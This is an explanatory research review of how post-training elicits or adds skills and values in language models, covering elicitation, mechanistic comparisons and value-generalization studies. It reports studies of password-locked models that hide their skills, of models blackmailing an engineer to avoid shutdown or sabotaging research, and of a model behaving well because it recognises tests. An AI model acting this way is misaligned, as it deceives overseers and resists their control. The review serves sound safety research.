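A test for latent skills should succeed on models that researchers know to have them. In 2024, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced models trained to hide certain skills and imitate a weaker model unless a prompt contained a password. The researchers then tried to recover the skills by fine-tuning the models without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the skills fully. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations. Fine-tuning was less reliable when good demonstrations were unavailable, as could happen if a model's hidden skills exceeded those of its testers.

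In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models whose skills were harder to recover. Prompting still worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning recovered the skill. An evaluator who tried only prompting would have concluded that the coding skill was absent. So when a simple method such as prompting fails, that is weak evidence that a skill is missing, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

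These experiments support the idea that existing skills can be brought out with little training, but they may make this look easier than it usually is. In the password experiments, fine-tuning on one hidden skill also released others, including some with different passwords. This suggests that the models had learned something like a shared switch, which a few examples could turn off. A skill that is rare only because a model has had little training in using it may have no such switch, and may take many more examples to become reliable.

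### When a small cost means a new skill

A new rule can also take little information to learn. Suppose a club tosses a coin, after a base model's training has ended, to decide whether its members will wear red or blue on Fridays. The model cannot predict the result. One example provides the missing bit, and the model may then answer every question about Friday's colour correctly. The EDL is one bit, although the information is entirely new. A short new procedure built from familiar operations could have an EDL almost as low.

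The number of bits also grows very slowly as a behaviour becomes rarer. An answer that the base model gives once in 1,000 attempts takes about ten bits to encode, and one that it gives once in a trillion takes about 40. Realistic sampling could find only the first, so learning to give the second counts as acquisition. Yet if one example were enough to make either answer reliable, the difference in EDL would be only about 30 bits. EDL and repeated sampling can therefore classify the same behaviour differently.

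Conversely, an existing skill can take many bits to bring out because of the training procedure. If a lower learning rate delayed the drop in the first invented case from two examples to 20, EDL would rise from 1.8 to 18 bits with the same model, data and final loss. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise keeping the training procedure the same across comparisons. More passes over the data can also change EDL. If they lowered the final loss in both invented cases from 0.1 to 0.05 bits, each EDL would rise by 50 bits, taking the first from 1.8 to 51.8.

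Small EDL values are hard to measure with large datasets because the formula multiplies the test loss by the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, an error of 0.002 bits in the test loss would change EDL by two bits, more than its value in the first case. Using fewer examples reduces this problem, and repeating the training with different samples and orders shows how much the result varies.

EDL can also miss a skill that is needed only occasionally. A new rule that saves two bits on 1% of questions improves the average by 0.02 bits per question, even if those are the questions an evaluator cares about most. A test of a dangerous ability would therefore need a dataset focused on that ability.

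"Generalizable" here covers only new examples from the same source. If both the training and test questions contain clues to their answers, as the PMC-VQA medical image questions do, learning those clues adds to EDL just as learning to read the images would. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL measures better prediction and not understanding, so a high value cannot show whether the model learned the clues or learned to read the images.

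So far, the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, where the labels exist before training begins. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit per attempt, and only about 0.08 bits on average if 1% of attempts succeed. These figures do not measure how much of that information the model retains or can use on new problems. Donoway and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later work, so EDL cannot yet show whether RLVR adds abilities.

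## Comparing the insides of base and trained models

Most of the tests so far look only at a model's predictions, but two models can make the same predictions in different ways. One trained model may solve an equation with parts that its base model already had but used less often, while another may have developed parts that compute something new. Researchers with access to the weights of a trained model and its base can look for this difference directly.

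Researchers call the numbers that a model's layers compute for each token its activations. Layers contain attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers compare models with a few standard tools:

- A probe is a simple classifier that reads some fact from a model's activations, such as whether a calculation contains a mistake.
- Pruning removes selected parts of a model to see which abilities go with them.
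- Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run, sometimes from a different model.
- Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour.

A probe shows only that information is present. The other tools change the computation, so they can test whether a part matters.

### A small change on top of an old ability

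In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they had chosen. One model learned to count how often a given letter appeared in a string, and that letter was almost always "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could succeed by counting "a" as before and adding one.

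Fine-tuning seems to have left the model's ability to count "a"s in place. The fine-tuned model no longer gave the number of "a"s, but a probe could still read that number from its activations. When Jain and colleagues pruned between 5 and 15 neurons, the model went back to counting "a"s and got worse at its new task. They call such a small, removable change a wrapper.

They found something similar in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After the first step, two of the models wrote twists in 12% of stories, the same rate as a control model that had seen no twists in pre-training. After 300 steps of retraining, those two wrote twists in 69% and 81% of stories, compared with 44% for the control. The two models had therefore kept the ability in some form while hardly using it.

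These experiments are stronger evidence that old abilities survive than that no new ones appear. The counting data allowed a shortcut, and the wrappers were clearest at low learning rates. When the learning rate was higher and some strings broke the pattern behind the shortcut, the model learned to count "b" properly.

### Moving parts between models

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the same kind of reuse in Llama-7B. The model read sentences such as "The apple is in Box F" and later had to name what Box F contained. The base model was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82%. In the base model, a circuit of 72 attention heads was enough to reach the same 66%.

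In the fine-tuned models, those 72 heads alone scored 73% and 72%, which the researchers report as 89% and 88% of full performance. But the base model already had most of that performance. Of the 16 points fine-tuning added, the 72 heads accounted for seven in one model and six in the other. The fine-tuned models' own circuits had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. Prakash and colleagues found that the extra heads did the same jobs as the original ones, and concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened the mechanism without changing how it works.

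They also patched activations from the fine-tuned models into the base model. Replacing the output of the heads that fetch the object's name was enough to raise the base model's performance to the fine-tuned level. This shows where the improvement takes effect but not where it arises, because those outputs already depend on the fine-tuned model's earlier layers.

Copying weights avoids this problem because the receiving model has to do the computation itself. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used both kinds of transfer to study models that switch away from a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to the values they take without the hint reversed most of these switches. Copying the base model's weights for such heads into the post-trained model barely changed its behaviour, so post-training had not created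 the tendency by changing those weights.

The final reinforcement-learning stage made hints more persuasive. Gupta and colleagues took the models from just before and just after that stage and swapped their attention patterns (which earlier tokens each head draws on) in six middle layers. When the hint was a user suggesting an answer, the swap moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level of hint-following. In the final round of controls, swapping six random layers never moved either model as much as 30% of the way. Training had apparently changed how strongly existing heads responded to hints. But most of the base models already followed hints in plain text, so there was little reason to expect this behaviour to need new mechanisms.

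### Steering a base model through a solution

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known recent argument for reuse. It compares nine reasoning models with their base models. Four of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, four by SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and one by both.

The researchers used activations to group the sentences in each reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 categories, such as breaking down a problem or performing a calculation. They then trained a steering vector in the base model for each category and combined the two models into a hybrid. Both models predict the next token from the text so far. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. Otherwise, the reasoning model's activations determine a category, and the base model writes the token with that category's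 vector added.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and the share of the gap between base and reasoning model that the hybrid closed.

| Base model | Reasoning model's training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
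| Qwen2.5-14B | SFT | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the models trained only by reinforcement learning, while steering roughly 5–12% of tokens. For the SFT models, the paper reports that the hybrids closed 11% of the gap, although its results average about 8% over the same tests. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, hybrids that used random directions instead of the trained vectors did worse than the base models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while SFT on another model's solutions teaches it new ones.

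Even if that is right, the gain is not necessarily elicitation. Choosing the next step can be the hard part of a problem. If the base model can perform all the steps but cannot order them usefully within the sampling budget, learning when to use them is composition by Li and Liu's definitions. The hybrid also relies on the reasoning model for these choices. The reasoning model processes the whole answer and determines where and how to intervene, much as it does in the token-swapping experiments.

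The vectors may also bring in part of the skill. The researchers fitted them to the reasoning model's next tokens, using its answers to almost 10,000 questions, and trained a small network alongside them to set how strongly to apply a vector each time. They were in effect fine-tuning a small add-on to the base model. Venhoff and colleagues reply that a handful of vectors, applied to few tokens, cannot carry enough information to produce correct answers. But choosing among 15 categories at 40 points in an answer can convey up to 156 bits, and specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only ten. The hybrid is unlikely to pass on answers this way, but the amount of information alone doesn't rule it out. A stronger control would fit the vectors to the base model's own correct answers.

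Some of the gap may also come from how the models were prompted. The base model received only the question, while the reasoning models were told to work step by step, and a different opening greatly changed Olmo 3's score. The low figures for SFT are also uncertain, because Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture what those models learned. For the 14-billion-parameter SFT model, 82% of the steered tokens on MATH-500 were in one category, restating the problem, so the hybrid had little chance to steer other kinds of step.

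### Following a probe through training

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 checkpoints of its RLVR training. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions to grade-school problems, for example by adding three to a number. They then trained probes to detect the mistakes from the activations at a later step. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random flawed example above a random sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

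For the added-three mistakes, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, a spread smaller than the margin of error. Scores for two other kinds of mistake were similarly flat. A new probe could score equally well even if the information had moved elsewhere in the activations, but a further test makes such a move less likely. Probes trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones reached 0.93 at the final answer but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps, so training had changed the activations mainly where the model states its answer.

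However, there was little improvement to explain. Accuracy on one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is three more problems out of the 128 tested. The earliest checkpoint had already been through SFT, preference training and 200 steps of RLVR, so the study compares stages of RLVR rather than a base model with a trained one. Detecting a planted mistake is also only one part of mathematics. A model could get better at choosing which operation to perform while its internal response to mistakes stayed the same.

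Probes can also pick up information that a model doesn't use. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that predicted whether a solution by Qwen2.5-3B was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's own confidence ratings were 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Steering the model away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by no more than three points, and patching in activations from correct solutions made its performance much worse. They conclude that the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but does not control it.

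That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The patching disrupted the model so badly that it could have hidden a real effect, and in one test, subtracting the error direction raised a larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. Still, reading a correct answer from a base model's activations does not show that the model could give that answer.

### Small internal changes and the dispute over reach

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, use internal evidence to explain why studies of pass@k disagree. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned early. If training moves the weights only a little, from θ₀ to θ, the trained model's outputs should be close to a straight-line extrapolation from the starting model:

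f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Theorists call this the lazy regime, because the network fits new data without substantially changing its internal features. The KL divergence between public models and their extrapolations was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained by SFT. For models trained from the same base, Qwen3-8B, it was 0.042 with reinforcement learning and 17.9 with SFT. The main directions in the activations also shifted much less under reinforcement learning.

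Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model in this regime improves quickly on problems that suit its existing features and slowly on the rest. Long training on hard problems can teach it to solve ones it couldn't before, but it then forgets how to solve easier ones. This forgetting hides the gains in mathematics, where a base model can already solve most test problems given enough attempts. The gains are visible on unfamiliar puzzles because the model has little to forget there.

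To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different parts of a mathematics dataset for 512 steps and measured pass@128.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems did the least damage, but it hardly increased the number of problems the model could solve overall. The gain on MATH-500 is a single problem, and with Llama-3.2-3B, training on hard problems lowered pass@128 on two of the three tests. The better evidence comes from problems the starting model had never solved. On these, pass@128 kept rising as training on hard problems continued, while the overall score fell. Resampling alone would solve some of these problems but would not explain a steady rise. The researchers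 ran each setting only once. They had also excluded every training problem that an earlier RLVR model could not solve, so they already knew the hard problems were within reach of training.

The explanation fits the conflicting results well, but the link to internal features is less certain. The extrapolation began to fail during the longest runs on hard problems, as we would expect if solving them required larger internal changes. But the model was also forgetting easy problems at that point, which could also have caused the failure.

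### Old features in a new procedure

Training can give a model a new skill even if its features stay the same. Suppose a base model's activations record whether a number is even and whether it is greater than ten, but later layers use only the first fact. Training could make those layers respond only to even numbers greater than ten. Probes for the two facts would score the same as before, but the model would follow a new rule. This can also happen in the lazy regime, because a network with billions of weights has an enormous number of existing features to combine.

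Fine-tuning seems to change the connections between a model's components more than the components themselves. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits during fine-tuning and found that the connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components they joined. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a Qwen model trained on science questions kept more of its original attention heads under reinforcement learning than under SFT. Deciding whether old components with new connections count as new machinery is much like deciding whether a combination of old skills counts as a new skill.

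Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, mapped the attention heads that mattered for mathematics problems before and after training, and called those that mattered only afterwards "emergent". SFT produced many emergent heads, most of which lasted. GRPO produced few, and they came and went as the reward fluctuated.

These heads all existed in the base model, however, so "emergent" here means newly important. The researchers also mapped the base model on its own typical openings, such as "To determine", but the reasoning model on openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some heads may have differed only because the text did. Switching off emergent heads in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a drop of one problem. Doing the same in a model with seven billion parameters raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

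### What would demonstrate new machinery

A convincing demonstration of new competence would start with a behaviour that the base model fails to produce in a large, stated number of attempts. Preferably, the model's training history would also be known. The string-rewriting task of Abdulsalam and colleagues meets both conditions. They also found that new strategies emerged only if pre-training had organized single steps into procedures that reinforcement learning could shorten, so researchers would need to check whether the base model already has a partial version of the mechanism behind the new behaviour.

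They would then have to find the parts of the trained model that produce the behaviour. Disabling those parts should remove the new behaviour and leave related ones intact, while disabling the same number of random parts should not have this effect. The base model should also fail to carry out the same computation when it reads the same text, including the trained model's partial solution. Otherwise the base model might already have had the machinery without using it, like the letter counter under its wrapper.

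If training added a new skill, copying the changed weights into the base model should give it that skill, while steering vectors fitted only to the base model's own answers, with a similar amount of training, should not. Patching in activations from the trained model would be weak evidence, because those activations may already contain the solution.

The method needs testing on known cases, such as a password-locked model, which has a skill but hides it, and a model that has learned an invented procedure. If steering closed 76% of the gap in both, the same result in a reasoning model would not show whether training had reused existing mechanisms or built new ones. Researchers should also set the pass mark in advance, as Gupta and colleagues did, because a large model has so many heads and layers that some will appear to matter by chance.

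## Testing whether a model has learned a value or its surface signs

All the tests so far depend on telling success from failure. A sum is right or wrong, and a program passes its checks or fails them. Honesty and kindness have no comparable check, because reasonable people disagree about what kindness requires, and the same sentence can be kind in one conversation and evasive in another.

A base model can already write honest and dishonest characters equally well. Given a story about a scrupulous accountant, it will probably continue with scrupulous actions, and given one about a fraudster, with fraud. Honest behaviour is therefore usually within its accessible support, and making that behaviour more frequent is elicitation by Li and Liu's definitions. The base model doesn't speak as one consistent character, so the question for values is mainly how widely and reliably the trained model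 acts on them.

Under pass@k, a model passes if at least one of k attempts succeeds, but a model that is honest once in 1,000 attempts is not honest. For a value, the more relevant figure is the chance that all k attempts are acceptable. If attempts are independent and each is acceptable with probability p, that chance is pᵏ, so a model that behaves honestly 99% of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of doing so 1,000 times in a row.

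*Value Drifts* (2025) defines a model's values as the latent positions behind its answers to questions that call for judgment, such as whether a country should stop immigration. This definition is enough to track how answers change during training, but it doesn't distinguish a model that holds a position from one that has learned which answer sounds right. Single answers are also unstable. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that a model's expressed values shift substantially after minor changes in context, and treats them as the joint result of training, the prompt and the model's written reasoning.

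### What would count as holding a value

A workable test is whether the model's behaviour still follows the value when the wording, setting and incentives change. Suppose a company trains a shop's AI assistant to be honest, using conversations in which customers ask about product faults.

| What changes | Test | Likely result if the model learned only surface signs |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A customer asks in slang whether a laptop is "any good" | The model praises the laptop and leaves out its faulty battery |
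| Setting | The model writes the product listing itself | The listing omits the fault |
| Incentives | The model's instructions reward it for each sale | The model denies the fault |

The surface signs should also have no effect on the model's behavior when the value is not at stake. A model that refuses to write a liar's lines for a play has reacted to the subject of lying, since the lines wouldn't deceive anyone.

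These tests help only when the value and its surface signs lead to different actions. For example, if every honest answer in the training data is also cautious, a model that learned only caution will pass any test where the cautious answer is also the honest one.

### Pairing a value with a style, then separating them

In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues deliberately created such a conflict. They used eleven values, six from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, and 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal address, which human raters had judged to be matters of taste. In a series of examples, an imaginary user always chose the option that combined one value with one feature. The test questions then paired that value with the other feature in the pair.

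In one item, a user is choosing software to review legal contracts. The user would rather avoid harm than correct past errors, and the tools that avoid harm also happen to adapt to their users.

| Stage | Option that avoids harm | Option that corrects past errors |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Adapts to the user (always chosen) | Keeps to fixed methods |
| Test question | Keeps to fixed methods | Adapts to the user |

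A model should predict that the user will now choose the tool with fixed methods if it attributes the earlier choices to avoiding harm, and the other tool if it attributes them to a preference for adaptability. The researchers call the share of predictions that follow the value the deep value generalization rate.

Across nine models and about 105,000 answers, the rate was 30%, ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The models learned about the user only from examples in the prompt, without weight updates, so the result shows which explanation already trained models default to, not what a model would learn from fine-tuning on the same choices.

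Random guessing between two options would score 50%. A score of 30% means that the models chose the option with the surface feature 70% of the time, so they had picked up a pattern from the examples, but not the intended one. The score doesn't show that they relied on the feature every time they chose that option, because a model that relied on it in 40% of cases and guessed in the rest would also score 30%.

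The result also doesn't show that the models reasoned badly. Every example supported both explanations equally, so one would expect more examples to make little difference, and going from a handful to 40 made almost none. A lawyer might also care a great deal whether software adapts to its user. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based prediction is not always the reasonable one.

Their human checks do not settle this. Participants who knew which value the user preferred predicted the matching choice in 91% of cases, but the surface feature never conflicted with the value in that check. None of the checks had people do the same task as the models, so there is no human score to compare with the 30%.

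In follow-up experiments, telling the models explicitly to go by the deeper value removed the ambiguity but raised the rate only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. The models did well when told which values the options expressed, which suggests that they had trouble inferring the value from the choices.

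Predicting a user's choices also differs from having values. A con artist may read other people's values better than an honest assistant does. The experiment with random preference weights showed that fine-tuning can give a model preferences that carry over to new choices, but no surface feature competed with the intended preference in that experiment.

### Comparing what models endorse with what they advise

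Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether models' advice matched their stated values. For each of 4,941 personal dilemmas, GPT-4o stated whether advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values. It then wrote the advice, and another model judged which values the advice supported. Three other models did the same for about 500 of the dilemmas.

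Agreement between stated and expressed values was 0.44 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels score about 0.30. Reasoning through four steps before giving advice lowered agreement in three of the four models. GPT-4o often endorsed benevolence and self-direction, but its advice matched those statements little better than chance.

Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring, which treats a value as neutral if the advice never mentions it. A model that endorses benevolence and then gives kind, practical advice could lose credit for not making the kindness explicit. The judge also agreed only moderately well with human annotators. The results are good evidence that a model's stated values predict its advice poorly, but weaker evidence that models abandon values they hold.

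### Training on reasons

In 2025, Anthropic placed models in fictional situations where, for example, an AI agent could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and some models did so. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of preventing this. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

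| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed an AI resisting almost the same temptation as in the tests. The researchers produced the third row's examples by giving the model extra instructions about honesty, transparency or respect for rules, then removing those instructions before training. The actions were equally good in both datasets, but the responses in the third row's dataset explained them better.

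The last row is the best evidence of a broader change, because in those examples the AI only advises a user who faces a dilemma, whereas in the tests the AI itself has to act. Training on test-like dilemmas lowered misbehaviour on the tests but not in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in an audit of overall misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern, since its training included test-like dilemmas and its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations very different from those dilemmas it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

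These results do not fully isolate the effect of reasons, because Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The rewriting may have improved the explanations, the judgments or both. Without it, misbehaviour was 19%, so advice on dilemmas was not enough by itself.

By the definitions used for skills, this is elicitation, because Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of cases and wrote the improved answers itself when given extra instructions. Training made good conduct more reliable and extended it to new settings.

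Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failures largely to patterns the model learned in pre-training. Most of its safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so when given tools and a dramatic scenario, it tended to continue the story as an AI in fiction might. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct was tied to the Claude character.

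They therefore also tried to change those expectations by training models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one comparison, training on a large set of both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so they had not fully taken on the character they could describe.

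### How far alignment training carries over

A less encouraging judgment came seven months later from inside the company that reported the successes above. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports more directly conflicting results. Training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in settings close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The later training may explain part of the difference. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour,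 which would reinforce what the documents had taught. Training a model to reason would not necessarily do so.

The form of the training data may matter too. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on conversations expressing political beliefs also behaved differently on a gender-bias task, although the effects weakened as questions became less related to the training. Models trained on documents about factory farming and other topics gave different opinions when asked about those topics directly, but their behaviour on further tasks did not change.

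Training against a known failure can generalize further. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in longer conversations and on larger models. This is compatible with Lindsey's assessment, because reducing a failure researchers can already measure is easier than instilling a value that covers failures nobody has thought of. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

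### Predicting value changes from the data

If researchers understood how training shapes values, they could predict the changes before training a model. In July 2026, a group attempted this with Olmo 3, whose post-training data is public. They first measured the seven-billion-parameter model's values after each stage, using 43,960 questions that each forced an implicit choice between two of 265 values. They converted the results into a score sᵢ for each value, such that

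P(value i wins over value j) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)].

A value whose score is one point higher than another's should win about 73% of the time.

The rankings changed most during SFT on ordinary instructions and during training on pairs of better and worse answers. They changed least during reinforcement learning, probably because its rewards came only from automatic checks. SFT made the model safer, and training on the answer pairs then partly reversed this.

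However, many of the apparent values reflected a single habit, refusing requests. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the answers that counted as most favourable were consistently refusals. A model that refuses more often therefore scores higher on these values, whether or not it responds to the reasons behind them. Across 12 frontier models, many value rankings correlated strongly with refusal, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Rewriting the test to exclude refusals weakened the connection but did not remove it, because safety-related values still tended to rise and fall together.

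To predict changes, the researchers represented each training example as a direction, using the model's gradients, its activations or a separate model of text similarity. They did the same for each value and ranked the values by how closely the average example pointed towards them. Most predictions were better than chance, and using 1% of the data gave similar predictions to using all of it. But knowing only whether refusals would increase or decrease would have explained much of the same change. The researchers called their overall results somewhat inconclusive.

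The method's most useful failure was on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness. It predicted a safer model because the preferred answer in each pair was safer than the rejected one. The model instead became less safe, because even the preferred answers were less safe than the ones it already gave. An example's effect therefore depends on the model's starting point as well as on what the example shows.

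Influence functions rank training examples by their effect on a behaviour, but the ranking does not explain why one example outweighs another. Averaging over the data addresses that question. A cleaner starting point is to teach values separately, as *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) does with base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families, using 5,000 examples for each of 66 values.

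### Whether a good enough imitation is the value

If a model passed every test of wording, setting and incentives, a sceptic could still say that it only imitates an honest speaker. One reply is that being honest may be nothing more than imitating honesty stably and across situations. People judge one another's values largely by conduct, and they would call someone honest who told the truth all their life, even when doing so seriously harmed them, without examining their brain.

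This is a good reply to a sceptic who cannot name any situation in which the imitation would fail. But it is hard to establish with a limited set of tests that the imitation is "stable" and "general". The superficial alignment hypothesis gives a reason for caution, since a model that has mostly learned a format may pass many tests that share the format. A model that follows the rule "be honest" may also behave identically to one that follows "do what evaluators approve of" whenever evaluators are watching.

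A model that has learned a value should behave differently from one that has learned only its surface signs when neither expects an evaluation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests fell to 0%, partly because the model recognized the tests. When researchers steered its activations to suppress that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Steering can disturb a model in other ways, so the comparison needs a control that steers in random directions at the same strength. The comparison can then show whether the model's good conduct depends on believing it is being tested.

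Other tests would change the role or the action required. A value should persist under a different name, but Claude's good conduct persisted only in part. A value should also lead to actions that look nothing like the training examples. For example, a model trained to answer customers truthfully might find a mistake in its finished work that nobody else has noticed, and reporting it would lower its score. A model that had learned only to be polite, to be cautious and to refuse would have no reason to report the mistake.

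Researchers could also change the model's internal estimate of a claim from true to false while leaving the text alone. An honest model should then stop asserting the claim, while a model that reacts only to familiar wording should continue to assert it.

Some philosophers would ask for more than reliable conduct. Ashkinaze and colleagues base their distinction between values and preferences partly on Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, the things people want to want. Asking a model whether it endorses its own honesty is a weak test, since a base model can write a convincing yes. A stronger test would let the model choose the instructions that another copy will follow, when the more honest instructions would earn a lower score. A thorough imitation would pass that test too, so it would examine more of the model's conduct without settling whether the model has anything more than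 the conduct.
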